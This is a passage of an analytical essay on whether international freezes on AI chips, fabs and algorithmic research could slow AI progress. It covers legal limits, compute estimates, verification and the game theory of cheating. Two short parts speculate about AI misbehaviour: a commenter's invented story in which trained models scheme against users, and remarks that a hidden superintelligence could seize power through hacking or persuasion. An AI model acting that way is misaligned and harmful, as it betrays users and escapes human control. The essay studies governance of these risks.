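The journals waited, but nobody had a system for giving the full papers only to scientists who needed them. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication. The US advisers changed their position in March after seeing revised papers, and both papers were out by the end of June. The request had delayed them by about half a year. Flu researchers also voluntarily paused the experiments for about a year.

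AI research today looks more like cryptography in 1977 than nuclear physics in 1940. Thousands of people in many countries work on it, they have no common enemy, and much of the foundational research is already public. The precedents suggest a publication ban by itself might delay a particular method by months.

### Free speech in the United States

The US Constitution would make a ban on publishing methods especially hard to enforce. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring him to get an arms-export licence to publish an encryption program, and two courts treated the program's source code as speech. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably also protects training algorithms, because people write and discuss them, but probably not model weights, which only instruct a machine. The Supreme Court has never settled the question.

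An order that stops someone from publishing is a prior restraint, which US courts almost never allow. In 1971, the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Judges asked whether publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, and the government lost. A court did find such a danger in the *Progressive* case, but the destructive power of hydrogen bombs was beyond dispute.

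A paper describing a way to make training 20% cheaper would be very unlikely to meet this standard, because someone would have to use the method to train a dangerous model, and the model would then have to cause harm. Mark and Scher warn that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint for a speculative danger, even a threat to human survival.

The government would find it easier to regulate what people do than what they teach or publish. Courts have repeatedly upheld limits on software based on what it does, including limits on code that helps people make untraceable guns. A law requiring a licence for large training experiments would probably be legally safer than one banning papers or lectures about them. The parts of Article VIII that forbid teaching and publishing are therefore likely to face the most legal difficulty in the United States.

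No US agency has the power to classify private AI research, so Congress would have to pass a law. Writing detailed rules through the usual process could then take an agency up to 90 days for an initial review, 60 for public comment and 90 for a final review. Over those 240 days, algorithms would become twice as efficient if their efficiency grows 3x a year, and more than three times as efficient if it grows 6x. Congress could exempt the agency from these steps, as it has for some other agencies, but the agency's definitions would still have to be clear and well reasoned enough to survive a court challenge.

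### Methods that nobody can recall

Barnett classifies threats to AI control by how hard they would be to reverse. He rates the spread of hidden chips as difficult but possible to reverse, because governments with enough political support could still find and remove them. He rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Chips also wear out, but a method can survive in papers, code and people's memories for as long as anyone finds it useful.

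Each year of delay therefore makes a freeze less effective. If methods become six times more efficient in the year before a ban, a training run at the agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP achieves what would have taken 6 × 10^24 FLOP a year earlier, which is more than DeepSeek-R1's training used.

A ban on research could let some knowledge and skills fade. A method that only works with a huge collection of training tasks or experienced engineers is harder to preserve than an equation. Simple, well-documented methods are the most likely to survive, and they are also the easiest for a small group to use.

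### When AI systems do the research

Rules like Article VIII's depend heavily on how few people can do this research. Governments can interview those people, offer them other jobs or threaten them with prison. But AI systems now do a growing share of the research, and Scher expects them to do much, perhaps all, of it by the time an agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need computing power but few or no human experts. Barnett thinks this would make rules aimed at human researchers far less effective.

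AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than people. They are also easier to monitor where governments can reach them, since reading an AI system's output raises fewer legal and moral objections than watching a scientist. Scher suggests several rules aimed at the systems themselves:

- **Limits on training.** An agreement could allow no more than 5% computer code in a new model's training data and require the model to score below a set level on tests of AI research.
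- **Checks on use.** Software could scan what people ask AI systems to do and flag forbidden research.
- **Approved models.** Chips could refuse to run any model that was not on a list.

Nobody can yet prove that a model lacks an ability, because better instructions or extra training may bring it out. Users can disguise their requests to evade checks on use. The nearest precedent for chips that run only approved models is software meant to stop people from copying films and music, which Scher notes has a poor record. Checks on use and lists of approved models also work only on chips that governments monitor.

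Limits on training would also not affect existing models. In 2025 Scher and colleagues proposed letting people keep using current models, partly because it was not obvious that those models could do much to advance AI research. A later agreement would leave more capable models in use.

Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep 16 H100s unmonitored. Together, these chips have 1,280 GB of memory, enough to hold the one-terabyte weights of a leading open model, so a small group could use them to run an AI that does research. Governments could lower the limit on chips, but they could not confirm that every copy of the model had been deleted, because nobody has a reliable way to verify this.

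## Would scarce hardware slow the algorithms too?

Researchers usually test a new AI method by training models with it, which requires chips. If they can find good methods only through large experiments, a hardware freeze would slow algorithmic progress even without a ban on research. If a few chips are enough, a hardware freeze alone would gain little time.

AI companies use a lot of computing for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research and development computing for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments. Chinese companies appear to divide theirs similarly. But these companies had plenty of chips, so the figures do not show how much computing the research needs.

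### What past discoveries took

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 methods used to build two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each method, Barnett added up the FLOP used in the research behind the original paper and recorded how fast the hardware was.

Some of the methods took very little compute to develop. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which eight H100s, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, could repeat in about three and a half hours. Nine of the 36 methods took almost no FLOP. Several of these only reorganise the same arithmetic, so developers can check them without training a whole model. Developing them can still require many chips at once. ZeRO, a way of splitting training across chips, was developed on hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

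Barnett then calculated how many of the methods a cap on computing power would have blocked. A limit of eight H100s would have blocked only about half, and so would a limit equal to the computing power used to train OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would let anyone keep 16 H100s unmonitored, twice the eight-chip limit.

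However, the computing used to develop a new method grew about 2.5x a year, excluding methods that took almost no FLOP. If that continues, the median method in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware used will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Caps near those levels might then slow research. Part of the growth may have happened because researchers had more chips to use.

Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments and most later tests at larger scale, so they understate how much computing power researchers used. They also exclude reinforcement learning and the secret methods of closed companies. But researchers with few chips would probably waste less computing power. The count also treats every method as equally valuable. If the half that a cap blocks includes the most important methods, progress would slow by much more than half.

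### Methods that pay off only at scale

A method can be cheap to invent but almost useless without a lot of computing. Suppose a new method saves nothing in a training run of 10^20 FLOP, but the saving grows by a factor of about 1.5 with every tenfold increase in the size of the run:

| Size of training run | Computing saved | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | None | 4 hours |
| 10^22 FLOP | 2.2x | 18 days |
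| 10^24 FLOP | 4.6x | 5 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10x | 500 years |

A scale-dependent method saves a larger share of computing in larger runs. One such method cuts a frontier company's computing by 90%, but cuts it by only a little over half for a group using 16 H100s for 18 days. A scale-independent method saves the same factor in every run.

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) sorted well-known methods into these two groups, then tested several of them on small language models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. In the table, a figure below 1 means the method needed more computing than the standard model.

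| Method | Expected type | Saving at 50 million | Saving at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (keeps a model's internal numbers in a stable range) | Scale-independent | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary embeddings (encode word order) | Scale-independent | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| Multi-query attention (shares memory between parts of the model) | Scale-dependent | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention (compares each word with only some earlier ones) | Scale-dependent | 0.52x | 0.96x |

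Sanderson and colleagues concluded that hardware controls might slow progress but could not stop it, because some methods help at any model size. Their experiments are weak evidence for sorting methods by whether they depend on scale. The supposedly scale-independent methods lost much of their advantage in the larger model, and neither form of attention yet saved computing. The two models tested differ in size by a factor of only about two, so the results are little guide to frontier models. For the biggest gain on their list, 20x to 50x from the transformer, they relied on results from the original transformer paper.

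Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared transformers with LSTMs, the older type of language model that transformers replaced. They trained both at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted the results to a curve:

avoidable error = *A* × FLOP^(−*α*)

Avoidable error is how much worse a model predicts text than a perfect model could. The exponent *α* was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, so the transformer's avoidable error falls faster as computing grows. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. The exponents imply that this advantage nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in computing. If the curves continue to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the scale the researchers use for 2023, it reaches about 350x.

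The other large scale-dependent gain came from choosing better model sizes. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended increasing a model's parameters much faster than its training data. Two years later other researchers showed that both should grow at the same rate, which gave a gain of about 3.7x at 2023 scale. Gundlach and colleagues could account for 3,360x of total progress between 2012 and 2023. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the new sizing rule contributed 88% of it. For a training run of 10^16 FLOP, total progress might have been 20x, less than Moore's law would give in ten years.

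Much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may therefore have come from one discovery, the transformer, which became more valuable as companies bought more chips. If their computing power had stopped growing, measured progress would have slowed even if nobody had restricted research.

The figures are very uncertain. The experiments ran for three days on eight old GPUs, and the researchers extrapolated to runs many thousands of times larger. A 25% change in the difference between the two exponents, in either direction, could put the total gain anywhere from 485x to 35,860x. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap. The experiments did not cover improvements in training data or the advances in reinforcement learning since 2023.

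### What an actor with small hardware would miss

The smallest runs in this research use 10^16 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in 25 seconds, and are far too small to worry a government. Sixteen H100s could perform 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in about 24 days, and at that size the transformer's estimated advantage is already 350x. A hidden group with 16 H100s would therefore keep most of the known gains of the past decade. Because of scale dependence, it would mainly miss out on future methods that need larger runs.

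Other evidence suggests small projects have gained a great deal. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that extra computing drives most progress at the frontier, but that the computing needed for more modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period it covers. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computing needed to match an existing level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. Some of this drop probably came from training small models on the output of larger ones. A freeze that held back the largest models would also limit what small ones could learn from them.

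Small groups may also be able to discover methods that only large ones can use. Many researchers consider experiments on models with under 100 million parameters unreliable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that the main problem was poor tuning. When they tried only four or 16 combinations of training settings at each model size, they saw no reliable pattern in how performance improved with scale. With 256, the pattern was clear enough to predict the performance of larger models.

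They then revisited the question of where to put the normalisation layers in a transformer, which had taken the field nearly three years to settle. Using models of 4 million to 134 million parameters, they reached the accepted answer with about as much compute as it takes to train a handful of billion-parameter models. Sixteen H100s could probably do that work within days. However, the researchers knew the accepted answer beforehand, and one way of extrapolating their curves to larger models favoured the other design. They also expect research on training data to need different techniques.

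A long shortage would change what researchers look for. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that past methods may favour large runs because developers expected to have more computing power every year. With a fixed supply, developers might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as some university laboratories do now. Algorithmic progress would then slow less than the historical figures imply, and the new methods would be especially useful to someone with a few hidden chips.

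### Whether researchers can replace computing

A company short of chips could hire more researchers to design its experiments more carefully. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, to measure how well researchers can substitute for computing. If *σ* is above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for scarce computing. If it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress no matter how many researchers the company hires.

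Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated *σ* from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their basic equation was:

log(research computing per employee) = *σ* × log(wage ÷ price of computing) + constant

Computing became much cheaper relative to staff, and companies responded by using far more of it per employee. This gives a *σ* of 2.58, which means researchers and computing can easily replace each other.

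Whitfill and Wu then measured computing by how many experiments near the size of a frontier model it could support. Frontier models grew faster than computing got cheaper, so each such experiment became more expensive. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that they needed the experiments. This version gives a *σ* of −0.10, effectively zero, which means that extra researchers cannot replace experiments at all.

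The data are too poor to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing, but the newer estimate for OpenAI implies that its research computing in 2024 was nine times its training computing. Their staff counts also include people who do no research. Both researchers also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls these estimates inconclusive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) likewise finds it unclear whether experiments must grow along with frontier models.

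Even if *σ* is close to zero, a freeze might not slow research as much as this suggests. If frontier models stopped growing, experiments would too, so a company with a fixed stock of chips could run as many as before. Hiring more researchers would not speed up its progress, but the chip shortage would not stop it.

AI systems that do research need chips to run. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Scarce hardware would therefore limit how many AI systems could do research, as well as the experiments they could run.

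The November 2025 forecast by Whitfill and colleagues assumes the closest link between computing and algorithms. It concerns AI's time horizon, the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. In their model, computing for experiments is the only input to research, and in the long run:

growth in algorithmic efficiency = (*λ* ÷ *β*) × growth in experimental computing

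Here *λ* measures how much research speeds up with more computing power, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If the percentage growth rate of computing power halves, so do those of algorithmic efficiency and the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that succeeds at them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the past trend suggests.

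These delays follow from the assumption that computing power limits research. The paper compared models that share a method, drawn from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, and found that time horizons rose fairly steadily with training compute. This supports the paper's account of how training improves a model, but it does not show that running fewer experiments would slow the search for better methods.

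### Did scarcity make DeepSeek efficient?

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known example of strong AI from restricted hardware. Its final training took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on H100s, and Sanderson and colleagues judge Llama's performance comparable to DeepSeek-V3's or worse. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* also presents DeepSeek-V3 as evidence on whether AI can advance when computing power is frozen.

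DeepSeek had good reason to economise on chips. Its chief executive said that the company's problem had never been money, but bans on advanced chips. Its engineers reduced the memory that attention needs, did part of the arithmetic with lower-precision numbers, and used a mixture of experts, a design that activates only a small part of the model for each token. Companies with plenty of chips had already used some of these ideas, so scarcity may have encouraged their use without having led to their invention.

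The hardware was also less restricted than the comparison suggests, because the H800 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100. US rules allowed its sale to China until October 2023, so DeepSeek probably trained V3 largely on chips that had reached the country before then. Its cluster of 2,048 chips was 128 times the size of the 16-chip group that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. Sanderson and colleagues also class mixture of experts as scale-dependent, with its greatest benefits in training runs above 10^23 FLOP.

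The 2.8 million hours cover only the final run. If that run took 10% of DeepSeek's research computing, as final runs did at OpenAI in 2024, the total would be about 28 million hours, enough to occupy the whole cluster for a year and a half.

DeepSeek could also use methods that others had developed with more computing power. DeepSeek had developed only five of the 17 methods that Barnett catalogued for V3, and Barnett thinks even this share is inflated because developers tend to cite their own work. In a worldwide freeze, no developer would have a competitor with more computing power to learn from.

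For the same reason, the gap between Chinese and American developers is a poor guide to the effects of a global freeze. Scher and colleagues put that gap at about six months in late 2025. If algorithms improve 3x to 6x a year, six months of progress is equivalent to having 1.7x to 2.4x as much computing power. A gap that small could mean that scarce chips barely slow research, or that discoveries spread quickly from companies with more chips. Models from 2026 will be even harder to interpret, because the United States began considering sales of the much faster H200 chip to China in January 2026.

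### What a slowdown would add to a chip freeze

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of the work by Gundlach and colleagues to estimate the effect of holding computing power fixed. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every seven months as training runs grew historically, but would have doubled about every 13 months, roughly half the speed, if every run had been held at 10^18 FLOP. Most of that slower progress would have come from the transformer.

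If this pattern continues, a cap on training runs would hold for longer than its designers expected, and governments would have less need to restrict research. Plan A would be harder to carry out, because it tries to slow algorithmic progress while letting training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035. Forethought argues that larger runs make scale-dependent methods easier to notice. For example, even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale.

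In the earlier example, the cost of a capability falls from $100 million to $10,000. The table adds two possible cases, in which algorithmic progress slows by a third or by a half. Halving the growth rate turns 3x a year into about 1.7x, and 6x into about 2.4x.

| | Methods had been improving 3x a year | Methods had been improving 6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 6.2 years | 4.2 years |
| Chips frozen, methods unaffected | 8.4 years | 5.1 years |
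| Chips frozen, methods slow by a third | 12.6 years | 7.7 years |
| Chips frozen, methods slow by half | 16.8 years | 10.3 years |

If scarce computing power halved algorithmic progress, a chip freeze would gain about ten and a half years at the slower rate instead of a little over two. At the faster rate, it would gain about six years instead of eleven months.

A freeze on chip technology alone would probably have a smaller effect, because fabs would keep making chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing grows about 3.3x a year. Better price-performance, at 1.49x a year, accounts for a third of that growth on a logarithmic scale, and rising spending accounts for the rest. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to the growth in computing, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, it would slow by a third, and the freeze would gain about six and a half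 years at the slower rate or three and a half at the faster one. To halve algorithmic progress, governments would probably have to limit the number of chips as well.

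## Why frozen fabs are easier to check than frozen ideas, and who gains by cheating

Defection means breaking a freeze, openly or in secret, while others keep to it. Whether it is worth the risk depends largely on how likely inspectors are to notice and how long the violation must stay hidden before the defector benefits. Limits on fabs are easier to enforce than limits on research in both respects.

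### What an inspector can see

A leading-edge fab would be very hard to hide. If one EUV machine supports about 48,000 wafers a year, a fab that finishes 50,000 a month needs about a dozen machines, a quarter of the number ASML sold in 2025. It also needs thousands of workers and a large, steady supply of electricity and very pure water. TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024, so inspectors would have years to notice such a site.

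A new AI method may leave almost no physical trace. Eight H100s could repeat the experiments behind the transformer in an afternoon.

| | Leading-edge fab | Research on AI methods |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | About a dozen EUV machines at roughly €240 million each | Often a few chips, sometimes none |
| People | Thousands | Sometimes fewer than ten |
| Time before it pays off | Several years | Possibly weeks or months |
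| Physical traces | A large building, power lines, water and chemical deliveries | Ordinary computers |
| Proof of a violation | Chips that a laboratory can measure | Code, notes or memories |
| Reversing it | Governments can close the fab | Copies may survive anywhere |

Cheating inside a legal fab would be harder to spot. Its engineers could improve the manufacturing process while the fab kept making permitted chips, so inspectors would have to measure samples of its output regularly. They would also have to account for every EUV machine, because even one could support a large secret supply of chips. Tracking the machines is feasible, since ASML has sold only a few hundred and services many of them itself.

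### How governments would check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describe how governments could check each other's use of AI chips. Inspectors would need to confirm that the work a data centre declares is accurate and follows the rules. They would also need to rule out undeclared work, both in known data centres and in hidden ones. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of verification:

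| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Each chip keeps a record of its work | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that the other side may not trust |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices check that declared work accounts for all the computing | Unsolved technical problems, and a need for separate trusted computers |
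| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted communications reveal violations | Other countries may be unable to check the evidence |

Baker and colleagues think each layer, once fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, so a cheat would then have to defeat all six. But they expect people could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, and many of the devices have not yet been built or stress-tested. The three layers that rely on people need less preparation, but how well they would work is unclear.

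The paper covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, but an illegal training run could be smaller. If 2,000 H100s each sustained 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, they would reach the 10^24 FLOP limit proposed by Scher and colleagues in about two weeks. Research on new methods can be smaller still, and when it needs few chips, network taps and power meters have little to measure, so governments have to rely on whistleblowers, interviews and spies.

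Scher and colleagues plan to use interviews and whistleblowers to enforce their research restrictions. To find chips, they would use supply-chain records, mandatory reports, power monitoring, intelligence work and short-notice inspections. They believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but admit that advances in AI could weaken it and that inspections could leak sensitive information.

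MIRI's governance team has since described more ways to check research. Auditors would work inside selected organisations, and governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers. A credible report could lead to an inspection within 24 hours. The coalition would also pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for an outside country to hire.

Fabs are easier to check than research groups largely because they involve more people. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 0.1% chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it within a year is then 63% for a group of 1,000, but 0.5% for a group of five. Loyalty and secrecy between departments could make the 63% figure much too high. China's secret EUV project involved a network of thousands of engineers, yet Reuters did not expose it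 until months after the team had finished a prototype, though this was still years before anyone expected it to make usable chips.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* gives a more optimistic view of human inspectors. It proposes placing them in AI laboratories and data centres, where they could question staff and examine equipment. It compares an unapproved training run to a plane trying to take off unnoticed by air-traffic control. The comparison is plausible for a large run at a known site, but a researcher can leave with a new idea and test it elsewhere.

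It is easier to confirm that a fab has closed than that it is still making only last year's chips. Data centres pose a similar problem. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a non-specialist, concludes that the technical tools for verifying workloads are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen, because inspectors could then tell permitted work from forbidden work.

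The verification hardware itself would be cheap compared with the data centres. In a summary of Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox put the cost of the first hardware at less than $10 billion. It would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

Even good records would leave room for small research projects. Larsen and Dean admit that their basic system, in which companies disclose how they use their computing, could not withstand determined cheating. They argue that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's computing, a company with a million H100s could misreport the work of 60,000 of them. That error might be tolerable for a rule meant to slow a company down, but audits this imprecise would be useless for enforcing a ban on experiments that need only 16 H100s.

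### Chips that inspectors fail to find

Plan A estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips, according to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*. Most of them are in data centres that each use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Customer records from Nvidia, TSMC and other companies would help inspectors trace the rest.

Chip smuggling shows how records can fail. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that, despite US export controls, smugglers brought the computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's AI computing power. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000. If the median is right, more than half of the smuggled computing power is missing from public evidence.

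This does not refute the 98.5% estimate. In Plan A's scenario, the world has computing power equal to about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, so a smuggled stock of 660,000 would be only 0.3% of the total. Inspectors would also have more power than export officials do now. But if an agreement began when the world had far fewer chips, the same stock would be a much larger share.

The missing 1.5% would be a lot of computing in absolute terms. In 2029 it would equal 3 million H100s, which could perform 10^26 FLOP in about a day. Plan A separately estimates, with 80% confidence, that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could hide 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States clear proof. One version of its scenario gives the secret project about 500,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 10^26 FLOP in about six days.

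Plan A nevertheless calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage, because computing power drives progress and legal projects would have far more of it. In its scenario, about half of the 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research, which is 200 times what the secret project has.

Controlling fabs also helps against chips that inspectors never find, because hidden chips might not last long. One participant in the discussion of Plan A thought that most GPUs break after about five years of use. That figure is uncertain, but if it is right, a project that could not get replacements would lose most of its computing power well before the decade was over. Better algorithms, however, could make the remaining chips more useful.

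### Could regulators slow research by more than half?

A commenter discussing the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A predicted that the plan's regulators could slow algorithmic progress by no more than about a factor of two. The commenter was more confident that governments could control GPUs, fabs and EUV machines, because they are physical objects, and preferred to dismantle the chip supply chain.

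The commenter supported this with an invented story. An Indian company publishes a paper about training data that makes its AI smoother to use, and India's lenient regulator approves the work. Academics then notice that the model also seems smarter, although standard tests do not show this. The American regulator has only 200 staff, who are also handling complaints about bias, persuasion and a data centre that harms fish. By the time the American regulator raises the matter with India, European and American companies have probably copied the method.

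A month later, new tests suggest that models trained this way may be more inclined to scheme against their users. The regulator takes another month to reach the US president, who has to persuade other world leaders to give up a method that companies everywhere are using. Regulators in this story fail even though nobody hides a laboratory, because they cannot tell quickly whether an approved change matters, and because each change competes with other diplomatic problems for leaders' attention.

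The difficulty in the story is real, but the factor of two is a guess. The commenter admits that regulators would have AI assistants and might steer companies towards safer methods. The guess is also about rules that let research continue, while Scher's guess that criminal penalties would cut research effort by 90% to 99% is about a much harsher policy. But Leicht and Singer (2026) also observe, in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with AI.

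Slowing research by half would still gain regulators about three years, though a successful ban would gain much more. If chips kept improving at the recent rate and methods had been improving 3x a year before the slowdown, the cost of a capability would take 9.7 years to fall from $100 million to $10,000, instead of 6.2. If methods had been improving 6x a year, it would take 7.1 years instead of 4.2.

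### How long a cheat must stay hidden

Suppose that inspectors have the same chance *p* of finding a secret project each year, and that the project needs *n* years before it pays off. The chance that it succeeds without discovery is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

The values below are illustrations, not estimates of real detection rates:

| Secret project | Yearly chance of detection | Years until it pays off | Chance of staying hidden |
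|---|---|---|---|
| Fab | 50% | 5 | 3% |
| Fab, with weaker inspections | 20% | 5 | 33% |
| Research group | 10% | 1 | 90% |
| Research group, with much stronger inspections | 50% | 1 | 50% |

Even if inspectors were as good at finding secret research groups as secret fabs, a research group would be far more likely to succeed, because it has to stay hidden for only a year. Besides making cheating easier to detect, governments can slow it down by keeping chips scarce, since a group that discovers a better method still needs computing power to use it.

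The formula assumes that inspectors have the same chance of finding a secret fab each year, even if earlier inspections missed it. Suppose instead that half of all secret fabs are obvious and inspectors find them in the first year, while the other half are too well hidden to ever be found. The detection rate in the first year is still 50%, but half of the fabs, rather than 3%, remain undetected after five years. Repeating the same inspections would not help, so governments would need several different detection methods.

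The number of attempts also matters. If 20 research groups cheated and each had only a 10% chance of escaping detection, the chance that at least one escaped would be 88%. If that group published its method, everyone could use it. A ban on research therefore has to stop almost every group, whereas few organisations could attempt to build a secret fab.

One supporter of dismantling the chip supply chain put the chance that spies would discover a government project with 100,000 hidden GPUs at over 70%. Spread evenly over five years, 70% is about 21% a year. The estimate is weak evidence about whether spies would discover a few researchers with a new algorithm.

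### When it pays to keep an agreement

Game theory gives a simple condition for two governments to keep a freeze. Suppose a government gains *R* each year while both comply, *T* while it cheats and the other complies, and *P* after the freeze collapses and both race. Cheating is tempting because *T* is greater than *R*, but *R* is greater than *P* because both governments prefer compliance to a race. The discount factor *δ* is how much a benefit next year is worth compared with the same benefit now.

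If one government detects cheating with probability *p* each year and responds by abandoning the freeze for good, the other gains by complying when

*δ* × *p* × (*R* − *P*) ≥ (1 − *δ*) × (*T* − *R*)

The left side grows with the chance of detection and the damage from losing the agreement. The right side grows with the temptation to cheat and with impatience. With the invented values *R* = 3, *P* = 1, *T* = 5 and *δ* = 0.9, governments need at least an 11% chance of detecting a violation each year. Inspectors who find half of all secret fabs each year would easily meet that threshold, while finding a tenth of secret research groups would fall just short.

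A government also has less to lose by breaking an agreement it expects to end soon. Alexander notes that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, whereas two successive treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons held for decades. If governments in the example expected a 5% chance of collapse each year, the detection rate needed to make compliance worthwhile would rise from 11% to 17%. At a 50% chance, even certain detection would not be enough.

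Participants in the Plan A discussion disagreed about whether fear of AI would remove the temptation to cheat. One thought that governments frightened enough to destroy their own EUV machines would not want a secret AI project. Another answered that each country can always gain power from an AI somewhat stronger than the agreed limit, and that countries that thought AI very dangerous would agree on a lower limit and then have the same reason to exceed it. A third pointed out that countries sometimes keep promises even when they would gain by cheating.

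The second participant is right if a small violation brings an advantage and little extra danger. Fear would deter cheating better if governments believed that any violation might kill their own people too, because cheating while others complied (*T*) would then leave a government worse off than mutual compliance (*R*). The effect of a freeze on incentives therefore depends partly on what governments believe about AI.

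The condition also assumes that the other government can still retaliate after discovering the violation. A superintelligence might give its owner enough power to prevent that. The decision then resembles a single gamble, in which cheating pays if

chance of staying hidden × gain > chance of discovery × punishment

If a secret fab had a 3% chance of staying hidden, a punishment worth just over 3% of the gain would deter it. Deterring a research group with a 90% chance of staying hidden would take a punishment more than nine times the gain, which governments might be unable to impose.

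### Why scarcity raises the prize

A freeze makes cheating more rewarding because it holds everyone else back. In the example above, increasing *T* from 5 to 10 raises the detection rate needed to deter cheating from 11% to 39%. If *T* is above 21, even certain detection would not deter it.

One of Plan A's writers objected that dismantling the chip supply chain would increase the gains from cheating. Under Plan A, a secret project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little because legal projects would have far more computing power. In a world that had given up advanced chips, the same project might improve its algorithms by a factor of 10 or 100 and approach superintelligence while governments were still negotiating over how to restart AI.

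Scher and colleagues' agreement would require every compliant project to stop at 10^24 FLOP. A cheater with 100,000 GPUs as fast as H100s could reach that limit in about seven hours and 10^26 FLOP in about a month. Under Plan A, those GPUs would be only 0.05% of the world's AI computing power in 2029.

The supporter of dismantling replied that a hidden AI could do less with its advantage in a world with little computing and few robots. It would have to build factories, drones and more chips, which other countries would notice and could bomb. Under Plan A, a government with a smarter secret AI could redirect some of its huge legal data centres and use existing robots.

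The disagreement depends on how much a superintelligence could achieve with few physical resources. If it needed years to build an industrial base, scarcity would make successful cheating less dangerous, even though it would widen the cheater's technical lead. If it could gain power mainly through hacking or persuasion, the lead would matter more.

Scarcity also gives smaller offenders more reason to cheat. Higher chip prices give smugglers more profit on each chip. A method that halves the computing needed is worth more to someone who cannot buy more chips than to someone who can. Governments would therefore need stronger enforcement as a freeze became more effective.

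### States outside the deal, companies and researchers

A country that stayed outside a freeze could benefit from everyone else's restraint without accepting the restrictions itself. MIRI's team says outsiders could undermine an agreement by racing ahead themselves, hosting secret projects for member countries, or developing methods that make small clusters more dangerous. The team adds that even harmless outsiders would need monitoring, and that small countries might refuse to join because they could not afford their share of that work.

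The team would make membership more attractive by giving members access to the coalition's computers for approved uses and helping poorer countries pay for monitoring. Members would use the agreement's export controls and sanctions and also ban imports of outsiders' AI services. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could launch cyberattacks against it and eventually seize or destroy its hardware.

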